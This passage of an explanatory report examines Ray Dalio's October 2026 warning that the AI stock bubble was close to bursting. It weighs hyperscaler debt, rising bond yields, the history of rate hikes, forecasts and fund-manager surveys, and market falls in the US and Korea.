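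The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, EconoTimes reported. This includes ordinary debt, so it fits the Fed's figures of roughly $800 billion and $3 trillion fairly well, even if the two central banks didn't count exactly the same companies. The Bank is concerned that joint ventures, special-purpose vehicles and circular deals can hide who carries the risk. It is also running an exercise on how private lenders and their investors would behave in a severe downturn, but won't publish the full results until the second quarter of 2027.

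Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, looked at companies that mostly don't borrow for AI. It found that about one-third of the firms listed in Singapore would be at risk in a severe AI downturn, according to a Business Times headline. "At risk" need not mean bankrupt, but the finding suggests that the effects could spread widely in an economy that exports electronics and depends heavily on world trade.

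In *Beyond Valuations*, the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City expects the risks of the AI buildout to extend beyond a sudden fall in prices to lasting changes in an unusually wide range of industries, lenders and markets. For instance, an electricity company may borrow for decades to serve a data centre whose tenant has signed a much shorter contract. If the tenant left, the company would still owe the debt, and other customers might have to pay for it through their bills.

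### Strong borrowers and weak ones

The usual reply to these worries is that the biggest borrowers are extremely profitable. Neil Sun, a portfolio manager at RBC Global Asset Management, told Bloomberg that the hyperscalers were in good shape and that demand for computing power was still very strong. He attributed October's strain to investors having too many new bonds to absorb at once.

The figures support him. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta generate about $700 billion of operating cash flow a year at their third-quarter rate. All seven companies in the Fed's study together owe only a little more than that, and 6% interest on $800 billion would be $48 billion a year. These companies could probably pay their lenders through a deep recession, although they might have to build much less.

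The telecoms companies of the 1990s had no such protection, which limits the Fed's comparison with their boom. WorldCom, for example, went bankrupt in 2002 with about $41 billion of debt and false profits in its accounts. But Yicai reports that AI investment may soon be growing faster than telecoms investment did in the 1990s, and the Fed noted that the hyperscalers' cash had reduced their need to borrow only until this year.

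Sun's argument covers the hyperscalers' own bonds very well. It covers several other groups of borrowers less well:

| Borrower | What repays the debt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | Large profits from many businesses | Spending more than the cash coming in, Microsoft excepted |
| Oracle | An established software business and new cloud contracts | Much more debt than cash, and a rating one step above junk |
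| CoreWeave and other neoclouds | Contracts to rent out computing power | A few large customers and chips that age quickly |
| Data-centre developers | Rent from tenants | Short loans that they must replace |
| Special-purpose vehicles | Rent and guarantees for a single project | Nothing else to fall back on if the tenant leaves |

A strong tenant helps the weaker borrowers, but sometimes less than it seems. Meta could easily afford to rent Hyperion for twenty years, but it can choose to leave after four, and the bondholders could then rely on its financial strength only up to the limit of its guarantee.

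A fall in value would hit Meta's shareholders if Meta's guarantee covers it, and the lenders if it doesn't. Meta's debt is as low as it looks only in the second case. The more hyperscalers support weaker borrowers, the less their reported debt reveals about their obligations, though people who defend AI borrowing sometimes cite both the low debt and the support as reassurance. The Fed thinks that large companies may end up absorbing losses from smaller ones, which would make their real exposure greater than their balance sheets suggest.

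The accounts of the official reviews mention no default by a large AI borrower, but there have been signs that lenders will refuse some projects. In December 2025, Blue Owl decided not to back a $10 billion data centre in Michigan that Oracle planned to use for OpenAI. Oracle replied that the developer had chosen a different partner and that the project was on schedule. A refusal like this does little harm if another backer is willing to fund the project.

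AI companies could still borrow at the end of October 2026, though lenders were asking for more interest. Morgan Stanley expected a busy November for new bonds after two volatile months. It would be far more serious if nobody were willing to lend, as Jay Cooke & Company discovered in 1873.

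## Interest rates up to the warning

Interest rates were under upward pressure when Dalio spoke. On 7 October 2026 the yield on ten-year American government bonds reached 5.361%, its highest since early 2002. The Treasury sold new ten-year bonds that day at 5.300%, the most it had paid at such an auction since November 2000, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Pays Highest Borrowing Costs Since 2000* (2026), a Dow Jones story. But Dalio also expected higher rates to burst the bubble, and the evidence for that is much more mixed.

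### Policy rates and bond yields

Central banks control the rate on very short-term loans, while investors set the yields on long-term bonds by buying and selling them. Three of the four main central banks in rich economies raised their rates in September 2026:

| Central bank | Policy rate on 7 October 2026 | September decision |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | 3.75–4% | Raised by 0.25 points |
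| European Central Bank | 2.50% | Raised by 0.25 points |
| Bank of Japan | 1.25% | Raised by 0.25 points |
| Bank of England | 3.75% | No change |

The Fed's increase was its first in three years, as Revell (2026) reported in *Federal Reserve hikes interest rates for first time since 2023*. The European increase was the second of 2026, and the Japanese one took the rate to a 31-year high, according to Xinhua's *Japan's central bank lifts policy rate to 31-year high, signals more hikes* (2026). In Britain, three of the nine voters wanted an immediate rise, as Nordqvist (2026) reported in *Bank Rate held at 3.75% in the UK*.

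Long-term yields had reached levels that many younger investors had never seen:

| Country | Ten-year yield | How it compares | Thirty-year yield | How it compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.36% (7 October) | Highest since 2002 | 5.61% (29 September) | Highest since 2002 |
| Britain | 5.50% (7 October) | Near its highest since 2007 | 6.03% (7 October) | Highest since 1998 |
| Japan | 3.12% (25 September) | Highest since 1996 | 4.04% (16 October) | – |
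| France | 4.92% (7 October) | Near its highest since 2002 | – | – |
| Germany | 3.51% (7 October) | Near a multi-decade high | – | – |

The ten-year American yield rose by almost 0.9 percentage points between July and September, the biggest quarterly rise this century, according to Reuters' *Why are world bond markets selling off again?* (2026). It was only a little above 4.7% during the August sell-off described in the World Economic Forum's *Bond sell-off* (2026).

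These yields look extreme mainly when compared with those after 2008, when central banks kept rates close to zero. The ten-year US Treasury yield was above 6% when the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000.

### Why yields rose

A long-term bond's yield is the average short-term rate that investors expect over the life of the bond plus a term premium, the extra return for tying up money for so long. If investors expect short-term rates to average 4.3% over ten years and a ten-year bond yields 5.3%, the term premium is one percentage point. Expectations about inflation and central banks mostly affect the expected short-term rate, while the supply of debt, which Dalio emphasized, mostly affects the term premium.

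Most reports put energy first among the causes of rising interest rates. The war with Iran had disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, and Brent crude, the international benchmark, cost about $100 a barrel on 7 October. Expensive oil raises inflation, which makes a bond's fixed payments worth less and gives central banks a reason to raise rates. The Straits Times' *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002* (2026) reported that investors in late September expected the Fed to make at least one more quarter-point increase by the end of the year and close to three more by the middle of 2027.

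American inflation was about 3.6% in August, and Fed chair Kevin Warsh pointed out that it had been above the 2% target for more than five years (Warsh (2026), in *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*). The Fed's economists blamed past tariff increases, energy costs and higher prices for consumer technology, which they said had risen because AI data centres were competing for the same components.

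Governments were also borrowing heavily. In June, Dalio said the American government was spending about $7 trillion a year and taking in $5 trillion, Lichtenberg reported. In Japan, where government debt is already twice the size of the economy, ministries asked for a record budget. France's budget talks led to nationwide protests and pushed its ten-year yield up by 0.17 percentage points on the day Dalio spoke.

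The Treasury sold $728 billion of debt in the week of Dalio's warning, according to Wolf Street's *US Government Sold $728 Billion of Treasuries this Week* (2026). The ten-year auction raised only $39 billion of that, and most of the rest was probably short-term debt that replaced older debt falling due. The yearly deficit of about $2 trillion is therefore a better measure of how much new money the government needs.

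AI companies compete with the government for some of the same money. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026), published on the day of Dalio's remarks, cite market commentary that heavy borrowing for AI had helped raise term premiums and Treasury yields. The Fed counted $680 billion of borrowing by AI companies from January to October. At that pace, they would borrow about $800 billion in 2026, equal to two-fifths of the federal deficit. Many of their bonds run for decades, so they compete most directly with long-term government debt.

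Dalio's explanation therefore has good support, although supply was one of several causes and nobody has measured its share. The AI boom's demand for loans and components was helping to push up the rates that he thought would end the boom.

Analysts and investors disagreed about whether yields would rise much further. Jens Peter Sorensen, chief analyst at Danske Bank, saw a risk that ten-year and thirty-year American yields would reach 6%, partly because of the hyperscalers' bonds. Michael Cloherty of CIBC Capital Markets said he had been waiting more than a month for big bargain hunters to appear. But Mark Dowding of RBC BlueBay Asset Management thought the sell-off had gone too far, and the investment strategist Jim Bianco was turning optimistic about Treasuries for the first time in six years.

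The government could also act to lower long-term yields. In August, they fell after the Treasury said it would buy back more of its old debt. If the government funds these purchases with short-term borrowing, investors have fewer long-term bonds to hold, but it has to refinance more often. Demand was strong at the 7 October auction, and the ten-year yield fell to 5.273% afterwards. By 30 October it was below 5%.

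### From yields to share prices

In the valuation formula, a rise in the discount rate from 8% to 9% lowers the price of a share with 4% growth by 20% and one with 6% growth by a third. The third quarter's rise of 0.9 points would have lowered the two prices by 18% and 31%, if nothing else had changed. For the prices to stay the same, next year's expected profits would have had to be 22% higher for the slower-growing company and 45% for the faster-growing one.

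The effect of rising yields on share prices depends on why yields rise. If investors expect annual inflation to be one percentage point higher, companies can probably raise their prices about that much faster. Both r and g go up, and the share price needn't fall. But if investors demand a higher return after inflation, r rises and g doesn't, so the share price falls.

The recent rise seems to have been mostly the more harmful kind. According to the Fed's minutes, real rates (rates after inflation) accounted for most of the increase in longer-term yields between the July and September meetings. Expectations of long-run inflation were stable. But real rates can also rise because of faster economic growth, which is good for profits. Economic data had been strong, and Warsh described productivity growth as strong too.

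Higher yields also make bonds a better alternative to shares. In October the S&P 500 traded at roughly 19 times expected profits, so those profits were about 5.3% of the share price, almost the same as the ten-year bond yield. Shares can still be the better investment, because profits usually grow while the payments on an ordinary bond are fixed. But Dalio had warned in June that rising long-term rates were squeezing the extra return that shares offer over bonds, and by October that extra return was smaller.

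### From yields to data centres

Higher rates also make new projects more expensive to fund, but the effect is small. In the earlier break-even test, $100 billion of data centres with six-year chips had to bring in about $19 billion a year to earn a 10% return. Earning 11% would take only 4% more revenue.

Most of the money goes on chips that must earn back their cost within a few years, so interest has little time to build up. A mistake about the chips' lifespan would matter far more than the interest.

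The largest companies can easily afford the higher interest, unlike some developers that must refinance soon. Higher rates will therefore probably hurt AI share prices well before they stop the hyperscalers from building.

### Why shares reached records anyway

The best-supported explanation is that rising profit expectations lifted share prices more than higher yields lowered them. The official who manages the Fed's market operations told the September meeting that the year's rise in share prices was "entirely attributable" to strong actual and expected earnings. Price-to-earnings ratios had fallen, but prices can still rise if expected profits grow enough. If investors pay 20 times expected profits instead of 22, a share still gains 10% when those profits rise by 21%.

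Higher yields may therefore have had the effect the formula predicts, but better profits hid it. The fall in the ratios doesn't prove this, because investors may also have doubted that the profits would last. Either way, the market had come to depend on rising profit forecasts. If the forecasts stopped rising, nothing would offset a further increase in yields.

Higher rates could also plausibly do their damage after a delay. Dalio said they had not done any yet. The Fed had raised its rate only three weeks earlier, and companies that had borrowed at fixed rates would not pay more until they needed new loans. Warsh said in September that he would be "hard-pressed to describe broad financial conditions as restrictive". But Dalio gave no deadline, so nobody can rule this explanation out.

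The link between yields and AI shares may also be weaker than Dalio suggests. Between the Fed's July and September meetings, two-year to ten-year yields rose by about 0.35 points, yet companies that benefit directly from AI investment did better than the rest of the market. If investors valued these companies mainly for distant profits, the rise in yields should have hurt them most.

Many of these companies already earn a lot, which makes their share prices less sensitive to interest rates. Nvidia's October price implied growth of 3.4% a year. At that rate of growth, raising the required return from 9% to 10% would cut the price by 15%, compared with a third for the share with 6% growth. An AI developer that hopes to make most of its money in the 2030s would be much more sensitive.

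### What rate rises did to earlier booms

Before September 2026, the Fed had carried out five main series of rate increases since 1994:

| Dates | Fed's policy rate | What the S&P 500 did |
|---|---|---|
| February 1994 – February 1995 | 3% to 6% | Fell about 9%, then rose by a third in 1995 |
| June 1999 – May 2000 | 4.75% to 6.5% | Peaked 9 months after the first increase and fell 49% |
| June 2004 – June 2006 | 1% to 5.25% | Peaked 39 months after the first increase and fell 57% |
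| December 2015 – December 2018 | 0.25% to 2.5% | Peaked 33 months after the first increase, fell almost 20% and soon recovered |
| March 2022 – July 2023 | 0.25% to 5.5% | Peaked 2 months before the first increase and fell 25% |

Three of the five included or preceded a bear market, a fall of at least 20%. That gives Dalio some support, but the timing varied so much that the Fed's September increase is weak evidence of whether a peak was close. The 2022 fall, for example, ended before the Fed had finished raising rates. The causes varied too, with bad mortgages causing most of the damage after 2007.

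Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the Fed, and Kenneth Kuttner estimated in *What Explains the Stock Market's Reaction to Federal Reserve Policy?* (2005) that an unexpected cut of 0.25 percentage points raises American share prices by about 1%. If increases have the opposite effect, an unexpected rise of a full percentage point would lower prices by about 4%, far less than the 20% in the formula. The formula assumes that the higher rate lasts forever, but investors usually expect the Fed to reverse its increases eventually.

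Higher rates could even make a bubble grow. Jordi Galí and Luca Gambetti argue in *The Effects of Monetary Policy on Stock Market Bubbles* (2015) that the overpriced part of a share earns no income, so investors will hold it only if they expect its price to rise at least as fast as their money would grow elsewhere. When interest rates rise, the overpriced part has to grow faster. In American data, they found periods when share prices fell after the Fed raised rates but later rose above their starting point. The result depends on what they assume about how strongly the Fed reacts to share prices, so it is weak evidence that higher rates are harmless.

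Moritz Schularick, Lucas ter Steege and Felix Ward reached a conclusion closer to Dalio's in *Leaning against the Wind and Crisis Risk* (2021). They studied rich countries since the nineteenth century and found that raising rates by more than usual during booms in credit and asset prices was more likely to trigger a financial crisis than to prevent one. The crises they studied were mainly banking crises, however, and share prices can crash without one, as they did in 2000. The study suggests that higher rates are most dangerous when borrowers and their banks are already overstretched. In October 2026, some data-centre developers fit that description much better than the hyperscalers or the largest American banks did.

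## Forecasts and press speculation about when and why

Dalio gave no date in Singapore, and he named several things that could burst the bubble. Within a day, news outlets were more definite about both the timing and the cause.

### How the press changed the warning

On 7 October, RT en Español's *Creo que estamos cerca* (2026) quoted Dalio's "I think we're close" in a headline that described the bubble as "a punto de estallar" (about to burst). But Dalio had said only that the bubble was close to the point where it would begin to burst, and a collapse can take years once it begins. The Nasdaq, for example, began to fall in March 2000 and reached its lowest point 31 months later.

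24/7 Wall St. also went beyond Dalio's words when it argued that a high inflation figure could hurt AI shares more than "any revenue miss". That claim is doubtful. If a bad inflation figure permanently raised the discount rate from 8% to 8.1%, the share with 6% growth in the valuation formula would lose about 5%. By comparison, Meta's shares lost almost 10% in July after it reported strong earnings. The claim makes more sense for the whole market than for any one company, because an inflation figure affects every company at once.

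The Business Index pictured a queue at the cashier's window and added that "the exit could get crowded fast". But no report quotes Dalio as saying that billionaires had started to sell or soon would.

The most precise forecast linked to Dalio came from "Digital Ray", a chatbot he released in November 2025 that draws on his books and speeches. In *I chatted to Ray Dalio's AI doppelgänger*, Pringle (2025) reports that it gave a 65–75% chance of a "meaningful correction" in AI shares by the end of 2026. The headline overstated this as a 75% chance that the bubble would burst in 2026. Investors usually call a fall of 10% a correction, and technology shares have one in most years, whether or not there is a bubble.

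The chatbot cited the dot-com crash and the railway boom, but getting a percentage from examples requires counting how often similar booms ended badly, and nothing in its answer suggests it did that. The answer isn't a reliable guide to Dalio's opinions either, because it was much more optimistic about government debt than he is. Lamont's 70% estimate also rests on judgment, but he has at least said what would raise it.

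### What might burst it

Investors and economists have proposed at least six triggers:

| Possible trigger | Who has named it | How it would lower share prices |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | Dalio | Investors require a higher return |
| Weak returns for companies that use AI | Rohit Sipahimalani, Temasek's chief investment officer; Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo | Customers buy less, so profits grow more slowly |
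| Regulation or a safety scare | Sipahimalani | Developers have to delay or withdraw products |
| Too much debt and a borrower that fails | Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund | Lenders charge more or stop lending |
| A flood of new shares | Dalio; Lamont | Buyers sell other shares to pay for them |
| AI that works too well | Slok | People lose their jobs and spend less |

Sipahimalani came closest to giving a date. He said there could be problems if users of AI don't see a good enough return "as we go through 2027", AsiaOne reported. His employer's chief executive, who shared the panel with Dalio, thought the "phenomenal" amount of capital going into AI could be more spread out, according to CNA's *‘Phenomenal’ amount of capital going into AI could be more spread out* (2026).

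The return to users is a harder test than the cloud companies' revenue. Customers may pay to experiment with AI for a year or two, but they will keep paying only if it makes them more productive. *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026), a Knowledge at Wharton article on finance professor Jessica Wachter's research, suggests that productivity may have to nearly triple to justify $1 trillion of spending.

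Sipahimalani's worry about safety was topical. In September the heads of the leading American AI laboratories had jointly called for slower development, and Anthropic planned to warn buyers of its shares about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Regulation wouldn't necessarily hurt every AI company, though. If a rule made them all slow down together, they could spend less on data centres without losing customers to each other.

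Slok set out two dangers at a European Central Bank forum that ended on 1 July, as ifeng's *AI究竟是福是祸？* (2026) reported. The investment won't earn the expected return if AI disappoints, but if AI succeeds and replaces many workers, their lower spending could tip the economy into recession. Adrian was most worried that technology companies and the investors who buy their shares were both borrowing more. If so, one fall in prices could force both groups to raise cash.

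These triggers can also set each other off. Slok discussed the threat that AI borrowing poses to the American bond market in an August podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* Heavy borrowing would raise interest rates, and higher rates would make a borrower more likely to fail. Because the triggers can interact, several people could plausibly claim after a crash to have named the cause.

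### A panel of finance professors

The University of Chicago's Clark Center asked its panel of finance experts whether the amount of money riding on AI puts the wider economy at risk, and whether the flow of money within the industry, such as suppliers funding their customers, adds to that risk. On 30 October, Chicago Booth Review published six of the experts' comments in *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?*

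On the first question, Loretta Mester of the University of Pennsylvania agreed, because the hyperscalers dominate the stock indices and have taken on more debt. Steve Kaplan of Chicago Booth also agreed, but thought the expected benefits made the risk well worth taking. John Cochrane of Stanford disagreed. He accepted that AI was a big bet, like the internet in 1999, but thought the worst dangers, such as wars and financial crises, hit many industries at once.

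They also disagreed on the second question. Darrell Duffie of Stanford thought these deals made the system more fragile. Jonathan Parker of MIT argued that they make it safer, because when chipmakers lend to their customers, more of any loss stays in the technology industry and out of banks and pension funds. Campbell Harvey of Duke was uncertain. The deals reminded him of Lucent and Nortel, which lent to their telecoms customers in the 1990s, but Nvidia's lending is small compared with its cash flow.

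Parker has a good point about loans from suppliers. It doesn't cover the data-centre debt that life insurers and pension funds already hold.

Six comments show the experts' reasons but not how the whole panel voted. Neither question covered whether AI shares were too expensive or when they might fall. Kaplan's answer shows that someone can see a large risk in AI without thinking it is a bubble.

### Bank of America's fund managers

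Each month Bank of America asks fund managers to name the biggest "tail risk", an unlikely event that would do great damage. Wallstreetcn reported the August results, and 金融界's *美银9月全球基金经理调查* (2026) reported the September results. The later figures come from 金融界, Коммерсантъ's *Bank of America* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026). "Net overweight" is the percentage of managers who hold more technology stock than their benchmark, minus the percentage who hold less.

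| 2026 survey | Managers | Money they manage | Biggest risk is an AI bubble | Biggest risk is a disorderly rise in bond yields | Net overweight in technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 203 | $581 billion | 32% | 27% | – |
| September | 190 | $512 billion | – | 33% | 30% |
| October | 161 | $453 billion | 23% | 31% | 37% |
| November | – | – | 34% | 13% | 12% |

The bank publishes its results around the middle of the month, so the December survey was not yet out on 5 December.

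The October survey ran from the 2nd to the 8th, so most managers probably answered before Dalio spoke. They were more worried about bond yields than about an AI bubble. By November, after both yields and technology shares had fallen, they were more worried about a bubble. The managers seem to be reacting to the news more than predicting it.

The November rise also looks more dramatic than it was, because each manager can choose only one risk. When fewer choose bond yields, other risks gain share. Bond yields lost 18 points and the AI bubble gained 11, which could happen even if no manager had become more worried about AI. Choosing a risk also doesn't mean expecting it to happen. EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026) reports that AI also came first in a separate question about what might disrupt markets.

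In October, 45% of managers expected an AI bubble in 2027 and 42% didn't. Dalio thought the bubble already existed and was close to bursting, so even the managers who expected one may have disagreed with him about timing. Meanwhile, managers held more technology shares relative to their benchmarks than at any time since August 2020.

The best evidence on Dalio's own trigger is a Bank of America survey of fund managers, reported in 金融界's *美银调查：超配科技股的基金经理比例升至37%* (2026). About 37% of the managers said they would move money from shares to bonds if the ten-year American yield reached 6%, roughly 0.6 points above its level on the day of his warning. Another 19% said they had already begun doing so. These are only stated intentions, and the managers oversee $453 billion, about 0.6% of the value of American shares. But if other investors plan to do the same, yields near 6% would be much more dangerous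 for shares than yields near 5%.

In November, fund managers made their biggest cut to technology holdings in 20 years but still held more than their benchmarks did, according to البيان's *أكبر خفض لرهانات الصناديق على أسهم التكنولوجيا منذ 20 عاماً* (2026), citing Bloomberg. About 38% thought companies were spending too much on AI, and 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital expenditure within six months. In September, 79% had expected no cuts during 2026. Both forecasts would be right if the first cut came in early 2027.

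The New York Fed's smaller survey, in which 20 of 23 contacts named AI, has a similar limit. Owen (2026) points out in *What the Fed's AI risk survey means for investors* that it counts how many people mention a risk, not how likely they think it is. The next most common answer was a fall in the price of risky assets (12 people, or 52%). A crash in AI shares would fit both answers.

### Betting on a burst

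On Polymarket, a betting website, a contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 20 cents implies a chance of roughly 20%. The contract on an AI bubble bursting by the end of 2026 cost 20.4 cents on 16 June, according to CryptoSlate's *AI bubble burst in 2026?* (2026). If the risk was spread evenly over the rest of the year, that price implied a chance of about 3.5% a month, or 9% between Dalio's warning and 31 December.

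The contract counts the bubble as burst only if three events from a list happen within 90 days, according to *ai bubble burst by*, a copy of the contract page that gives an undated price of 24%. One event is a 50% fall in Nvidia's shares. Another is one of five other suppliers, including TSMC and Broadcom, closing at least 50% below its record high. If AI shares lost 40% over a year, many people would say the bubble had burst, but a bet on a burst could still lose.

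The chatbot's 65–75% and the betting market's 20% are compatible because the first was for a correction and the second for a collapse, both by the same deadline.

The price is also weak evidence because so few people were betting. In June the contract had 235 traders with about $85,000 at stake, an average of about $360 each. Only about $15,000 was available to trade against, so one determined person could have moved the price.

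### Those who weren't convinced

BNN Bloomberg reports that Luria, the D.A. Davidson analyst who saw no bubble "at least not yet", also argued that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were trading at low valuation multiples compared with their own history. That is hard to reconcile with a bubble. Nvidia's figures support his argument, unless a bubble is inflating its profits.

On 12 November Krugman discussed the question with Bernstein and Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. Krugman was "surprisingly uncertain". He found the valuations hard to understand, because the biggest spenders of the dot-com years captured little of the internet's benefits. But he also didn't see the popular enthusiasm of earlier bubbles. He recalled that bars showed financial news instead of sports in the late 1990s, and that television had shows about flipping houses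 before 2008. Lamont's evidence of many new investors suggests there is such enthusiasm now, though people can put money into index funds without talking about it.

Bernstein argued that AI was a bubble. He and his colleague Ryan Cummings had compared what AI companies were spending with what they could plausibly earn, and found a large gap. When they first wrote about it in October 2025, companies were paying for most of the investment from their own cash flow, so the borrowing since then was an added worry. Bernstein had sold some of his AI investments and owned no SpaceX shares.

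Furman changed his mind from day to day. His best argument for a bubble was that AI customers can switch easily. A user who asks Claude how to cut their bills may get advice to try ChatGPT and instructions for moving their files. As models improve, older and cheaper ones also become good enough for most people. Both points suggest that AI companies could create a lot of value but keep little of it as profit.

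Furman countered that Anthropic doesn't need a high chance of taking over the economy to justify its price. If a dominant Anthropic would be worth $20 trillion and a failed one nothing, a chance of just under 5% would justify a valuation of $965 billion. This resembles Pástor's argument and has the same weakness, which is that nobody can tell a 5% chance from a 2% chance. Furman keeps his savings in a global stock fund, so he was in effect betting that there was no bubble.

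He was also cautious because he had been wrong about Tesla. In April 2017 he decided it was a bubble because it was worth more than Ford or General Motors but made far fewer cars. The shares have since risen about 2,000%, and would have to fall by more than 95% to return to their price at the time.

### Why dates fail

Even if AI is a bubble, a crash date that everyone believes can't be right. If investors agreed that AI shares would crash in March, they would try to sell in February, and the crash would come then. Some would foresee that and sell in January.

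The trigger can be just as hard to predict. In August, 72% of fund managers surveyed by Bank of America thought the Fed would not raise rates before the November midterms. By September, the share who expected an increase before the midterms had grown from 22% to 41%.

Suppose that AI is a bubble and has the same chance of bursting every month:

| Chance of bursting each month | Bursts within 3 months | Bursts within a year | Still going after 2 years |
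|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 22% | 62% |
| 5% | 14% | 46% | 29% |
| 10% | 27% | 72% | 8% |

Someone who knew that the bubble had a 5% chance of bursting each month could say that a burst within a year was about as likely as not, but couldn't name a likely month. Three months without a burst wouldn't prove them wrong, because the bubble would usually last that long even if the monthly chance were 10%.

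Prices also have to rise quickly to keep investors in a bubble they know about. If the price has a 5% chance each month of falling 40%, it must rise 2.1% in each month it doesn't crash for investors to break even on average. That is 28% a year for as long as the bubble lasts. Gains that large could explain why fund managers held so many technology shares in October while many of them expected a bubble.

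It also makes selling early expensive. If the price rises 28% a year and then falls 40%, selling a year before the crash avoids a 23% loss. Selling two years before the crash leaves an investor with almost the same amount as never selling, ignoring interest and dividends.

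## What markets did after the warning

Dalio spoke hours after New York stocks closed at a record on 6 October. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 finished that day at 7,818.93 and the Nasdaq Composite, which covers nearly every company listed on the Nasdaq exchange, at 27,599.79. By the close on 4 December, the S&P 500 had fallen 6.7% and the Nasdaq Composite 12.4%. So far, Dalio has timed this warning much better than most of his previous six.

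But the ten-year Treasury yield also fell over those two months, from about 5.3% to 5.02%. Dalio had expected higher rates to burst the bubble. If AI shares fall on a day when yields also fall, something other than higher rates probably caused that day's drop.

| Date | S&P 500 | Nasdaq | Ten-year yield | What reports emphasized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October | −1.1%, to 7,719 | −1.9%, to 26,693 | Jumped from under 5.17% to over 5.32%, then eased | High inflation |
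| 16 October | −1.2% in the afternoon | −2.4% in the afternoon | – | AI companies' debt |
| 22 October | −1.2%, to 7,663 | −2.6%, to 26,009 | Fell from 5.13% to 4.97% | Borrowing costs, high share prices |
| 5 November | – | – | – | Heavy losses in data-centre shares |
| 4 December | −1.5%, to 7,297 | −2.4%, to 24,187 | Fell from 5.08% to 5.02% | OpenAI's revenue, trouble at Nvidia |

Nobody can attribute any of these falls to one speech. The S&P 500 lost only 0.2% on 7 October itself, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Treasury yields touch multi-year highs* (2026).

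### Inflation and debt in mid-October

Chip shares began to slip at once. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies listed in America, fell on each of the four trading days to 12 October, even though the ten-year yield eased from 5.29% to 5.24% over the first three. The fourth fall, of 2.6%, followed a warning from Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, at another conference in Singapore. He said a lack of capital could hold back the AI buildout more than a lack of chips, memory or electricity, as Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as tech shares slide* (2026) reported. His argument is close to Dalio's, and his company sells chips to the companies that would run short of money.

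The market moves on 14 October fit Dalio's theory best. The US reported that consumer prices had risen 3.7% in the year to September, more than economists had expected. Bond yields jumped, and AI shares led the stock market to its worst day since July, according to the Associated Press's *US stocks drop to their worst day since July as inflation worsens* (2026). The companies that depend most on borrowing fell furthest. CoreWeave lost 15.5% and Oracle 8.8%, while the big hyperscalers mostly lost around 2%. Shares in small American companies, many of which need loans to grow, fell 1.9%.

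24/7 Wall St. had predicted that the next inflation figure would affect AI shares more than earnings would. The figure moved the whole group at once, but Nvidia fell 3.2% that day, less than the 7% Meta lost on 22 October after its profit fell short of forecasts.

Some of the day's losses had causes other than interest rates. Shares in Dell, which makes AI servers, fell 11% after the bank Barclays downgraded the company. The shares had quadrupled in 2026 before the downgrade.

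Two days later investors sold technology shares again, and this time CBS News listed worries about AI debt first among the causes. The Nasdaq was down more than 650 points that afternoon. The S&P 500 probably recovered a little before the close, because its 1.2% fall on 22 October still counted as its worst day since July. Technology shares had their steepest weekly drop since June. The yield on ten-year Treasuries fell from about 5.22% on 13 October to 5.13% on 21 October, so a lasting rise in government borrowing costs can't explain that week's losses.

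### Korea's second bear market of the year

South Korea's stock market fell much further. Its main index, the Kospi, depends heavily on the memory-chip makers Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix. *KOSPI's biggest October rout problem* (Lee, 2026) puts the index's loss at 20.7% over the seven trading days from 6 October, the day before Dalio spoke, to 15 October. A fall of that size meets the usual definition of a bear market.

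The Kospi had already fallen more that summer, losing 44% between 19 June, when it peaked at 9,385.59, and 29 July. It then climbed back above 7,000, but on 15 October it closed at 5,554.22, about 41% below that peak.

The reported causes changed within days. On 13 October the Kospi was down more than 7% during trading after reports that CXMT, a Chinese rival, was catching up in memory chips (Chan, 2026, *South Korea's Kospi index sinks more than 7% on semiconductor share sell-off*). American yields were easing at the time. The index fell 7.57% on 15 October, the morning after the American inflation report. *Black Thursday* (Lee, 2026) linked that fall to fears that AI companies would have to pay more to borrow.

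Korea also has unusually good data on who was selling. On 13 October foreign investors sold a net 4.54 trillion won of shares, while pension funds and similar institutions bought only 51 billion won, about 1% as much. Pension funds had little room left to buy, and Samsung had finished a 15 trillion won share buyback on 6 October, the day the slide began. This looks a lot like Dalio's theory, in which prices fall when sellers need money and few people can supply it.

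But foreign selling was probably too small to explain most of the fall. Foreigners sold a net 3.6 trillion won on 15 October, while the market lost nearly 400 trillion won of value. On Gabaix and Koijen's estimate that each won sold lowers the market's value by five won, their selling would have reduced the market's value by about 18 trillion won, less than 5% of the actual loss. Foreigners had also sold a net 200 trillion won since January, yet the Kospi was still up about 60% for the year. Most of the fall on 15 October probably came from investors agreeing that chipmakers were worth less, which can lower prices with very little trading.

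Net foreign selling does not include forced sales by Koreans, and some funds had to sell. A fund that promises three times the Kospi's daily move might have $100 of its investors' money and $300 of exposure to Korean shares. If the index falls 7.57%, the fund loses about $23, which leaves $77 of its investors' money and $277 of exposure. To get back to three times $77, it has to sell about $45 of exposure the same day, regardless of price. Dalio had singled out such funds in the summer. Lee reports that bargain hunters were now mainly buying these funds, whereas in July they had also bought ordinary ones.

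The Kospi rose on the next two trading days, then fell 3.7% on 20 October to 5,552.74, almost exactly its level on the 15th (IANS, *Seoul stocks slide nearly 4 pc on AI jitters, unrest in France*, 2026, citing the Korean agency Yonhap).

### From late October to December

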